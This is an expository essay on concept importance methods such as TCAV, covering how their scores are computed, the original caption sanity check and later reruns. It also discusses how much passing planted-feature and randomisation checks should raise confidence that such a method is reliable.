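# How far passing controlled sanity checks justifies trust in concept importance methods

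## Concept importance scores and how they are checked

A concept importance method scores how much a trained model's output depends on a concept people can name, such as stripes, the colour red, or a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. The models are mostly neural networks, which compute predictions through many layers of numbers that mean little individually. Older explanation tools produce saliency maps, which score single pixels. These can show where in a photograph the output is sensitive, but the viewer still has to work out what about that region mattered, and each map covers only one photograph. A concept importance method gives one number for a concept and a whole class, such as how much "striped" matters to "zebra".

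The best-known method is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They used it to confirm that red matters to "fire engine" in widely used image classifiers, and found that the concept "female" matters to "apron". They also applied it to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, a sign of more advanced disease got a fairly high score, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

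Acting on a concept importance score makes sense only if the score is right, and nobody knows the right score for a medical model in real use. Researchers therefore test their methods on models where they do know the right answer, usually because they set it up themselves.

### From example pictures to a score

The analyst defines a concept such as stripes with two sets of photographs, one of striped things and one of random subjects. For some of Kim and colleagues' concepts, 30 pictures of the concept from a search engine were enough. The pictures can come from outside the model's training data, and the concept does not have to be one of the model's labels. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer, which are the numbers the layer outputs for each picture. If the layer has *m* units, each picture becomes a point in *m*-dimensional space.

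Next the analyst trains a linear classifier on these points to find a flat boundary that separates the striped photographs from the random ones. The separation is rarely perfect, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual accuracy at 80 to 95 percent. The concept activation vector (CAV), written *v* below, is the arrow of length one that is perpendicular to the boundary and points to the striped side.

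So far nothing connects *v* to the model's output. To make the connection, cut the network in two at the chosen layer. Write *f(x)* for the activations that the lower part produces from input *x*, and *h* for the upper part, which turns activations into the zebra logit (the raw score for "zebra", before the network converts it into a probability). Now take a zebra photograph, push its activations a tiny distance ε along *v*, and ask how fast the logit changes:

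S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit rises with each unit's activation, and the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A positive S means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which that happens:

TCAV score = (number of zebra inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra inputs)

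The arithmetic is easier to follow in an invented layer with only two units. Suppose three striped photographs give activations (5, 4), (4, 6) and (6, 5), and three random ones give (1, 1), (3, 0) and (2, 2). The simplest linear classifier takes the difference between the two averages, here (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by the length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows v applied to five zebra photographs. The gradients differ between photographs because the upper part of the network is not linear. The last column comes from a second run, explained below.

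| Zebra photograph | Activations | Gradient of the zebra logit | S with v = (0.6, 0.8) | S with v = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 6) | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | (4, 5) | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | (6, 4) | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (3, 6) | (−2, 0.5) | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| 5 | (5, 3) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.55 |

In the first run, four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs of the values. If the fourth photograph had S = −8, the score would still be 0.8, although the average sensitivity would drop from 0.26 to −1.18. A TCAV score near 1 therefore means that the concept's influence is positive for nearly all inputs of the class, but that influence could be tiny.

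Suppose the analyst had drawn different random photographs, with average activations (1, 2). The difference becomes (4, 3), the vector becomes (0.8, 0.6), the sign for photograph 3 flips, and the score falls to 0.6, even though the model and the concept of stripes are the same. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) traces run-to-run shifts in TCAV to this dependence on random reference samples. The sign-based score is least stable for concepts with weak influence.

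As a safeguard, Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure with fresh random sets, typically 500 times, and use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5, the value expected of a meaningless direction. If four runs gave 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, their mean would be 0.75 with a standard error of 0.05, giving t = 5 and p of about 0.015. That is below Kim and colleagues' threshold of 0.025, which is the customary 0.05 halved to correct for multiple testing. Nicolson and colleagues use a similar test, but they train 30 CAVs per concept, compare the scores with those of CAVs trained on one random set against another, and require p below 0.01.

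A significant result on this test does not measure how important the concept is. With 500 runs of the same spread, even a mean score of 0.52 would be significant. The runs also share one set of concept photographs, so if every striped photograph happens to show grass, all 500 vectors will partly reflect grass, and the test will not detect this.

### Encoding a concept and using it

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a layer encodes a concept, such as stripes, from whether the model uses it. The accuracy of the linear classifier indicates whether the layer encodes the concept, meaning that someone could read its presence off the activations. The sensitivity S is supposed to indicate whether the model uses the concept.

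A network can encode a property that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a version of the training data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to recover tense from the networks' internal sentence vectors. For one architecture, the probe was 82.8 percent accurate, compared with 82.9 percent when the same architecture was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Chance was 50 percent. The networks' pretrained word vectors explain part of this result. When a network of that type started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to about 61 percent. Pretrained vectors don't explain all of it, because in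 synthetic tasks the networks encoded properties well above chance even when those properties were distributed as pure noise.

So a good CAV is not evidence that the classifier relies on the concept. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a framework for auditing benchmarks, states this point as a proposition. It constructs a case in which the classifier depends on something other than a given variable. A readout can recover that variable from the representation, but setting the variable to any value leaves the classifier's output distribution unchanged.

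A poor CAV is also weak evidence that a model doesn't rely on a concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image networks that count objects. It uses patching, which means copying activations from one run into another to see whether the prediction changes. In the middle layers, patching changed predictions even where probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that belonged to the objects, but patching those parts did not change the prediction.

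*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing or changing the information and observing the downstream effect. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) presents an early example for language models, a method that deletes a property from the representation and measures the damage to the main task. TCAV's derivative is also this kind of test, because it measures how an output responds to a change, if only an infinitesimal one. But the change is a step along *v*, and the analyst names *v* after what the chosen photographs show. A high score is evidence that the model uses whatever *v* picks up, but it doesn't establish that *v* picks up stripes.

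### What a faithful score should track

Reliance, in the sense that matters to the doctor or the engineer, is about the input: would the output change if the concept changed and everything else stayed as it was? Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, made this precise. They treat a picture as the product of a process that takes in concepts (objects, background, lighting) and gives out pixels. The expression do(C = c) means that someone reaches into this process and sets concept C to the value c, leaving the other concepts alone. For a classifier output *f*, the causal concept effect of changing C from c to c′ is

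E[f | do(C = c′)] − E[f | do(C = c)]

where E is the average over inputs. If a classifier gives "zebra" an average probability of 0.75 with the stripes in place and 0.30 with the stripes edited out, the effect of stripes is 0.45. One can also ask for the effect on a single input, and *CEBaB* (2022), which applies the idea to language models, defines both versions. The single-input version matters when a concept raises the output for half the inputs and lowers it for the other half, because the average is then zero for a model that relies on the concept everywhere.

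The do-operator separates the causal concept effect from a correlation. Goyal and colleagues drew pictures of a single bar and trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical. In one dataset, 90 percent of the horizontal bars were red and 90 percent of the vertical ones were green, so colour predicted orientation well. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour, so recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. The causal concept effect of colour was zero, but TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) makes the general point that TCAV captures only an association between concept and prediction, not a causal effect.

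Under this definition, the effect depends on how the concept is changed, since pasting a fixed picture of a car onto a street scene is not the same as photographing the street with a car parked there. The definition also assumes that a concept can be changed on its own, which is false for mutually exclusive concepts. And a TCAV score is a share of inputs between 0 and 1, so its units differ from those of a change in output. We can still expect a faithful score to have the right sign, rank concepts in the right order, and stay neutral when the effect is zero.

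### Three kinds of check

In a planted-feature check, the experimenter adds a signal to the training data that gives away the label, then trains a model on that data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all pre-puberty patients in a dataset for estimating bone age. They made other versions with a striped pattern or a blurred background, and trained clean models for comparison. A concept importance method should give the tag a high score for the pre-puberty class in the contaminated model but not in the clean one. Nicolson and colleagues instead designed a dataset in which the concepts a model needs are known. Their Elements dataset consists of computer-drawn shapes, with classes such as "striped triangles", so a classifier can reach high accuracy only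 by using both stripes and triangles.

In a randomisation check, the experimenter destroys something that the explanation should depend on and looks for a change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared explanations of a trained network with explanations of the same architecture with random weights. It also compared a network trained on true labels with one trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise them. An explanation that is the same in both cases cannot reflect what the model learned, and some popular saliency methods gave nearly the same explanations. With concept scores, the experimenter can also randomise the concept by replacing the striped pictures with an arbitrary set. The linear classifier still returns a vector, but its scores should not consistently lean either way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained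 and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activations down into candidate features, and reported the result stated in its title. A practical advantage of randomisation checks is that they do not require knowing how much the model relies on any concept.

**Reference effects.** The experimenter measures the causal concept effect directly and compares the method's scores with it. This requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. Such pairs are easy to make for the coloured bars, because the program that draws them can redraw them in the other colour. For natural photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce the pairs, but they acknowledge that it can inherit the correlations it is supposed to remove, for instance by adding cars when asked for bicycles. The reliability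 of the comparison then depends on the quality of the edits. However, the check can use concepts that occur naturally in the data, and because the reference is a quantity, it can cover concepts with small or zero effect as well as dominant ones.

### Verifying that a model relies on a planted feature

A model does not necessarily use a planted signal. The network in the bar experiment did not use a colour cue that was right nine times out of ten. Before judging a concept importance method, the experimenter therefore has to establish by some other means whether the model relies on the signal.

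Adebayo and colleagues do this in the X-ray study with what they call the spurious score. Take the inputs that lack the planted feature and that the model does not assign to the feature's class *j*. Add the feature to each and count how many switch to *j*:

spurious score = P( prediction for x with the feature added = j | prediction for x = j is false )

Suppose a model assigns 400 untagged X-rays to classes other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag changes its prediction to pre-puberty for 372 of them. The score is 372/400 = 0.93. Adebayo and colleagues call a model "spurious" if its score exceeds 0.85 for one of the planted signals, and "normal" if its score stays below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

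The spurious score is a causal concept effect whose output *f* is 1 if the model predicts class *j* and 0 otherwise. The inputs are chosen so that *f* is 0 without the tag, so the average of *f* with the tag minus the average without it is the share of inputs whose prediction switches to *j*. This gives the planted-feature check a sound basis but also makes it coarse, because it counts only changes in the predicted class. If a tag raises the probability of "pre-puberty" from 0.10 to 0.45 while another class stays on top at 0.50, that input does not count toward the score.

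Researchers can also remove the feature at test time. In their original TCAV experiment, Kim and colleagues wrote captions into the training images, then tested each network on images without captions. They treated the remaining accuracy as an approximate measure of how much the network had relied on the picture.

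## What the original TCAV caption experiment established

The caption experiment by Kim and colleagues is the standard example of a concept importance method passing a controlled sanity check, and later researchers have reused its design.

Kim and colleagues took pictures from three arbitrary classes (zebras, cabs and cucumbers) and wrote a caption in each one. A noise parameter *p* sets how often the caption is wrong. At *p* = 0, every picture of a cab has the word "cab" at the bottom, so a network could label the training data perfectly by reading the word and ignoring the vehicle. At *p* = 0.3, each picture has a 30 percent chance of getting a random word such as "rabbit" instead. At *p* = 1, every caption is a random word, so reading it barely helps.

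Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different *p*. Noisier captions make a network more likely to learn what the objects look like, but *p* alone does not determine what a particular network learns. They therefore tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy should stay high if the network had learned to use the picture and fall if it had learned to read the caption. They call the result an approximate ground truth.

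The TCAV part of the experiment used two kinds of CAV. The image CAVs came from photographs of each class, and the caption CAVs came from pictures with the caption intact and all other pixels randomly shuffled.

For cabs, accuracy without captions was high in all four networks. Kim and colleagues concluded that these networks used the image more than the caption at every noise level, and TCAV gave the image concept a high score in all four. For cucumbers, the networks differed in which they used more. Accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the image concept. Kim and colleagues reported no such comparison for zebras.

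### The comparison with saliency maps

Kim and colleagues then asked whether saliency maps could convey the same information. They recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used the two networks with 0 and 100 percent caption noise. Each participant saw maps from only one network and did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two kinds of map (Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, the participant looked at four pictures with their maps, rated on ten-point scales how important the image and the caption each were to the model, and said how confident they were.

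Participants who saw the maps identified the more important concept correctly 52 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Fifty people doing six tasks makes 300 judgements, and if these were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 46 to 58 percent, so the participants did no measurably better than chance. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For cabs in the network with perfect captions, they thought the caption mattered more, but the network's accuracy on images without captions indicated the opposite.

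This is a poor result for saliency maps, but it can't be compared directly with the TCAV result, because the participants had to judge from four heat maps, whereas the researchers themselves compared the TCAV scores with the accuracies. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a later review that Kim co-wrote, states that users given TCAV scores in the experiment almost always identified what the model depended on. However, the original study gave no participants TCAV scores, and the paper reports no such result. The review also describes one of the two networks as depending on the text and the other on the object, although the original paper found that for cabs both depended mainly on the object.

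Kim and colleagues make claims of varying strength about TCAV. In their paper, they conclude modestly that it "can be a useful technique in an analyst's toolbox". In the slides for their conference talk, they call the study a "sanity check experiment" and put an equals sign between accuracy without captions and the importance of the image concept. They also promise a quantitative measure of a concept's importance "if and only if your network learned about it", a much stronger claim that needs more support from the experiment.

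### Whether caption-free accuracy measures reliance

Removing the caption shows whether the network can classify the picture alone, but not whether the picture or the caption determines its answer when both are present. Suppose a picture of a cab adds 2 to the network's score for "cab", while a caption adds 5 to the score of whichever class it names. Without a caption, "cab" wins by 2 to 0 and the network is right. With the caption "cucumber" on the same picture, "cucumber" wins by 5 to 2. This network relies mostly on captions, yet it classifies every uncaptioned cab correctly. The table compares it with two other invented networks.

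| Invented network | Cab without a caption | Cab captioned "cucumber" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the picture | Right | Right |
| Uses both, but gives the caption more weight | Right | Wrong |
| Uses only the caption, and answers "cab" when there is none | Right | Wrong |

Something close to the third network has turned up in practice. In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) reran the experiment with the same three classes but replaced the captions with tags, each a letter in a coloured square (Z for zebra, T for taxi and C for cucumber). When every training image had its tag, the network ignored the Z and learned to detect the T and the C and classify everything else as a zebra. It would therefore classify every untagged zebra correctly without recognising anything about zebras, and its accuracy on the caption-free test would be taken as evidence that it relied on the picture.

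The published results do not show whether Kim and colleagues' networks had a default answer of this sort. The networks would classify caption-free cabs accurately if they recognised cabs, but also if they labelled every image without a familiar word "cab". Counting how many caption-free zebras and cucumbers they also labelled "cab" would distinguish the two explanations, but Kim and colleagues do not report that count.

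A fall in accuracy when captions are removed is better evidence of what a network relied on than accuracy that stays high. If the network stops recognising cucumbers without the caption, it probably relied heavily on the caption. Some of the fall could still occur because a network trained only on captioned pictures has never seen one without a caption. The reference values for cucumbers at low noise are therefore fairly convincing, more so than those for cabs.

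De Santis and colleagues used a test that avoids much of this problem. They put the wrong tag on every test image (a Z on the taxis, a T on the cucumbers and a C on the zebras) and checked whether the network's prediction matched the object or the tag. The last column of the table covers this situation, which distinguishes the first network from the other two.

### How much evidence the agreement provides

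Four networks and two reported classes give eight comparisons between a TCAV score and an accuracy. These comparisons are not independent, because the cab and cucumber results come from the same four networks. The image is also the right answer in all four cab comparisons, so a method that always returned "the image" would get all four right.

The four cucumber results provide most of the information because the right answer changes between them. If the TCAV score rose at every step, it put the four networks in the correct order, which a score unrelated to accuracy would do by chance one time in 24. That is respectable for a small experiment, but Kim and colleagues trained one network at each noise level. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can rely on different things, so with only one network per level, we can't separate the effect of the noise from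 chance differences in training.

Kim and colleagues also did not quantify the agreement with a correlation or any other measure, or set a margin beyond which they would have called the result a failure. They write that the score "closely mirrors" what the network attended to, and the reader has to judge this from a plot. The plot makes the agreement look more exact than it can be, because accuracy and the TCAV score both run from 0 to 1 but measure different things. Accuracy is the share of correct answers and the TCAV score is the share of positive sensitivities, so they need not be equal even when TCAV is right, and only the direction and order of the changes can count as evidence.

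A more recent audit, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026), ran the version of TCAV in Captum, a software library, on 13 classifiers. Its rule for passing required the right result in three of four settings. For one control, the outcome depended on how the rule handled two concepts tied for the highest score. TCAV passed in all four settings if a tie counted as highest, but the rule broke ties by the order of the concepts, which affected two of the settings. A written rule lets readers see how much such a choice affects the outcome, which they can't see when researchers judge a plot by eye.

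There is still a good case for the caption experiment. TCAV could have failed it, since the cucumber scores could have stayed flat or moved the wrong way. The experiment compared the scores with the networks' behaviour, which was measured independently of TCAV. The most persuasive result is the difference between cabs and cucumbers, because the two classes shared the same networks and noise levels. The TCAV score rose with caption noise for cucumbers but was high throughout for cabs, and accuracy followed the same pattern. A score that merely rose with caption noise would have risen for both. Saliency maps were a common way to explain image classifiers, but people given them for two of these networks did no better than chance.

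### The missing test for false positives

This contrast can't rule out that TCAV was picking up what the networks encoded rather than what they used. A network gains little from learning what a cucumber looks like if its training captions are perfect, but it can hardly succeed any other way if the captions are random words. As the captions get worse, networks would therefore tend both to encode cucumbers better and to use that encoding more. A method that measured only how well a layer encodes cucumbers could have followed the same curve and passed.

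To distinguish encoding a concept from using it, we need a network that encodes the concept without using it, and a method that gives the concept a neutral score. The experiment nearly included such a case. In the network trained with 100 percent noise, the caption gave almost no information about the class, but the network might still have encoded it. A high score for the caption in that network would have been a false positive. In their discussion, however, Kim and colleagues compare only the image concept's score with the accuracy.

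Even a neutral caption score would have been hard to interpret, because the examples of the caption concept show a readable word surrounded by shuffled pixels. If the comparison set consisted of ordinary photographs, the linear classifier could have separated the two sets by the shuffled pixels alone, and the resulting CAV would have had little to do with captions.

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), including Kim and another of the original TCAV authors, later ran a cleaner version of this test. They used Goyal and colleagues' pictures of red and green bars, but made colour independent of orientation. A small network learned to tell horizontal from vertical bars with 100 percent accuracy on test images. The task didn't require colour, although the network's layers encoded it. TCAV's significance test nevertheless marked colour as influential in two of the three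 layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but TCAV's score doesn't show this because it counts only their signs.

Schrouff and colleagues also noticed that TCAV's released code compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures, while the paper compares them with 0.5. They used the code's version after consulting the original authors, so the paper's simpler test did not cause the false positive. In the melanoma audit, Captum's TCAV also failed the negative control, where a method should find nothing.

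De Santis and colleagues reran the experiment to test TCAV against the harder reference. They trained one network without tags and four more with tags on 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the images. On the untagged network, TCAV correctly gave high scores to the objects and neutral or negative scores to the tags. On the other four, it gave high scores to both, even where accuracy on wrongly tagged images had dropped and objects and tags clearly did not matter equally. De Santis and colleagues conclude that TCAV may show whether a network has learned to associate a concept with a class, but can't show how much the concept contributes.

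The rerun was not an exact replication. It used coloured squares, which are easier to pick out than words, and its networks may have differed from the originals. De Santis and colleagues were also presenting a competing method that did better on the same test. We therefore can't say which difference explains why TCAV tracked the changes in the original experiment but missed them in the rerun. But the wrong-tag test puts the object and the tag in conflict, and removing a caption does not. The rerun therefore deserves more weight where the two experiments give different results on TCAV's ability to rank concepts.

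## Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and strength of evidence

TCAV passed the caption experiment and then did badly on several harder checks. How this record should affect a decision to use TCAV on a medical model depends on what a pass shows, and researchers disagree about that. Some treat passing as a minimum requirement, so a failure rules a method out but a pass does not establish that it is reliable. Others treat a pass as evidence of reliability whose strength depends on the check. The most sceptical view is that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability, because reliable methods sometimes fail and unreliable ones sometimes pass.

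### Passing as a minimum requirement

An edge detector, a simple tool that traces the outlines in a photograph, shows why a minimum requirement is needed. It uses no trained model, so it can't explain one. Yet its output can look like an explanation, because the outline of a bird is roughly the part of the image a viewer expects a bird classifier to use. In their work on saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that failed their randomisation check, produced maps much like an edge detector's. Such maps can't help anyone debug a model. They write that "we can safely reject the method" if it is insensitive to something the task depends on.

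This argument requires only that any adequate explanation of a model must depend on the model, which few people would dispute. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the randomisation check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) studies metrics that score how well a word such as "pet" describes the inputs that activate a single neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. One common metric, recall, measures how many of the pictures that activate the neuron fit the description. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", because recall ignores the animals that don't activate the neuron. Another metric, precision, has the opposite fault and gives a perfect score to "dog", which leaves out the cat. To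 detect these faults, the paper uses two tests, one that removes some of the correct concept labels and one that adds extra labels. A metric passes a test if its score falls. Only 5 of 18 metrics passed both tests, and the paper describes passing as "a necessary (not sufficient) condition" for a reliable metric.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same words about concepts, calling their learnability "a necessary (albeit not sufficient) condition" for a correct explanation. A method could pass every planted-feature check and still produce explanations whose concepts are not learnable.

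Passing a check can be necessary for a method to be reliable without being sufficient. If every reliable method passes the check, then a method that fails it is unreliable, but a method that passes may be unreliable too. Similarly, a competent driver must be able to read a number plate at twenty metres, but many people who have never driven can also do this, so the test doesn't show that someone can drive.

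Researchers and auditors sometimes come close to inferring that a method is reliable because it passes a sanity check. *SUNY* (2023), which introduces a saliency method, describes the randomisation check as validating whether a method "can be considered as a reliable explanation", and reports that its own method passes. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, asks for documentation of a sanity check that "proves the effectiveness or plausibility" of the explanation method. Its example is to retrain the model on shuffled labels and look at the new heat maps. This test can show that the maps depend on what the model learned, but not that they represent it accurately.

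### How much a pass raises the probability

Passing a sanity check can count in a method's favour without proving it reliable. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends benchmarks on roughly this basis. Benchmarks have brought incremental improvements elsewhere in machine learning, and interpretability researchers can build them from models whose workings they know.

How much a pass should count depends on how often reliable methods pass the check and how often unreliable ones do. Bayes' rule combines the two rates:

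odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | reliable) / P(pass | unreliable)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 100 of 200 hypothetical methods are reliable, so a randomly chosen method has a 0.5 probability of being reliable. Suppose also that 95 percent of the reliable methods pass the check and, because it is easy, 60 percent of the unreliable ones do. Of the 155 methods that pass, 95 are reliable, so a pass raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.61. Of the 45 that fail, 5 are reliable, so a failure lowers the probability to 0.11. The second row of the table shows a harder check, which only 10 percent of the unreliable methods pass.

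| Unreliable methods that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

On the easy check, a failure is much more informative than a pass. The extreme case is a strict minimum requirement, which all reliable methods pass. Failing it lowers the probability that a method is reliable to zero, but if 60 percent of unreliable methods still pass, passing raises that probability only to 0.625. To make a pass stronger evidence, a check therefore has to fail more of the unreliable methods, because passing more of the reliable ones helps little.

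The starting probability matters too. If only one method in five is reliable, passing the easy check raises the probability that a method is reliable from 0.20 to only 0.28, and passing the hard check raises it to only 0.70.

Several easy checks can replace a hard one if they are independent. Five passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6, give a combined ratio of about 10, slightly more than one pass on the hard check. But independence is a strong assumption. If a method passes with a hospital tag because it responds to any small, high-contrast patch, it will probably also pass with a coloured square, so the second pass adds almost no evidence.

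Nobody knows how often unreliable methods pass the checks in use. The overall pass rate gives a rough upper limit, as long as unreliable methods pass no more often than reliable ones. In the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, 5 of 18 metrics passed, which puts the limit at about 28 percent for those metrics. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports a full randomisation test on a synthetic dataset in which every method compared passed. All of them may well depend on the model, but the test gives no reason to choose one over another. Experimenters can measure the pass rate of unreliable methods more directly by running the check on deliberately bad methods.

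### Severe tests

Philosophers of science have a closely related idea, the severe test. The term comes from Karl Popper, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo developed the idea for statistics. Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the test had a high probability of giving a worse result if the hypothesis were false. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) uses the phrase "bad evidence, no test" for the outcome of a method that is practically guaranteed to find agreement.

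Here the hypothesis is that a concept importance method is reliable. The easy check above would have caught an unreliable method with a probability of only 0.4, and the hard one with a probability of 0.9. Neither figure depends on how many methods are reliable to begin with. Mayo distinguishes how well a claim has been tested from how probable it is. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before they tested the claim well, around 2012. Similarly, a method can have good mathematics behind it and be plausibly reliable even though nobody has yet given it a test that it would probably fail if it were unreliable.

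*The Certainty Bound* (2026), a preprint on scientific reliability, divides a test's true detection rate by its false alarm rate, giving a ratio of the same form as the one above. It calls the ratio only "severity-like" because Mayo's concept of severity also depends on which particular error the test probes.

This qualification matters for sanity checks because a method can be unreliable in many ways. Mayo objects to likelihood ratios that compare a hypothesis with a single rival. One white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it favours "90 percent of swans are white" over that rival by an infinite ratio, but it does very little to rule out that only 30 percent are white.

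A planted-feature check can have the same weakness. Suppose half of the unreliable methods ignore the model and pass 2 percent of the time, while the other half respond to whatever the network encodes, whether or not the network uses it, and pass 90 percent of the time. An experimenter who considers only the methods that ignore the model gets a likelihood ratio of 47.5 and a probability of reliability of 0.98. Including both kinds lowers the probability to 0.67.

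| What the method does | Probability before | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks what the model uses | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Ignores the model | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracks what the model encodes | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

Passing the check almost rules out the possibility that the method ignores the model. But it raises, from 0.25 to 0.32, the probability that the method fails to distinguish concepts the model encodes from concepts it uses. The caption experiment also left that possibility open.

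A blog post, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, gives a real example. Distributed Alignment Search tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The analyst swaps part of the network's internal representation between two inputs and counts how often the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the predictions were right in 87 to 95 percent of cases over three runs. The figure was at most 39 percent on a network with random weights, and about 50 percent with shuffled labels or meaningless variables. The post's author still calls the tests "clearly not conclusive", partly because they included only obviously wrong algorithms. A plausible but wrong algorithm might also have scored well.

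Mayo's other objection concerns selective reporting. If an unreliable method has a 10 percent chance of passing each version of a check and its developers try ten independent versions, it has a 65 percent chance of passing at least one. If they report only that pass, readers will think the method passed the hard check, when the test it passed was slightly easier than the easy one. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, whose Bayesian account Mayo criticises, hold that the evidence in a given set of data stays the same however severe the test was. The disagreement matters less for the calculation here because its inputs are error rates, but those rates have to reflect everything the developers did, including the attempts they did not report.

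Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability methods must produce claims that are "falsifiable, reproducible, and predictive". A sanity check can show that a method is wrong, but it is a good test of reliability only if an unreliable method would probably fail it.

### How a reliable method can fail

The calculations so far assume that reliable methods pass 95 percent of the time, which sceptics have reason to doubt. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, comes closest to the view that passing is neither necessary nor sufficient. She writes that a sanity check is "not a task-independent indicator" of whether a saliency method is valid, because the method, model and task interact.

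A reliable method can fail because the model never used the planted feature, as with the network that ignored colour in the bar experiment. A reliable method would give colour a neutral score, and an experimenter who assumed the model relied on colour would count that as a miss. Suppose this happens in one planted model out of five, and a reliable method passes only 5 percent of the time on those models. Its overall pass rate drops from 95 to 77 percent. If unreliable methods still pass 60 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the method is reliable from 0.5 to 0.37, compared with 0.11 if all the models had been verified to use the planted feature. Checking the spurious score first, as Adebayo and colleagues did in the X-ray study, prevents most of this loss.

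A similar problem arose in the debate over attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each word contributes at a given step. As Chaszczewicz recounts, Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 that they could shuffle these weights with little effect on the output, and concluded that the weights do not explain the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the test shows little if the model would do just as well with equal weights on every word. They dropped the datasets where this was true, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the remaining datasets, the case against attention as an explanation was weaker.

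The experimenter can also be wrong about what the network uses. Someone who assumed that a network trained with perfect captions must rely on them would have counted TCAV's high image score for cabs as an error, but the test without captions suggested that the network did recognise cabs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a way to avoid such mistakes by compiling a simple program directly into a network's weights, so that the network carries out exactly that program.

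Even when the right answer is known, the result of a check can depend on how the experimenter processes the scores. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers of an image network, the maps from Integrated Gradients kept much the same pattern of large and small values, but their signs were scrambled. The maps from before and after were still clearly correlated when the signs were removed, which makes the method look insensitive to the model. With the signs kept, the correlation dropped to about zero almost at once, so the same method looks sensitive.

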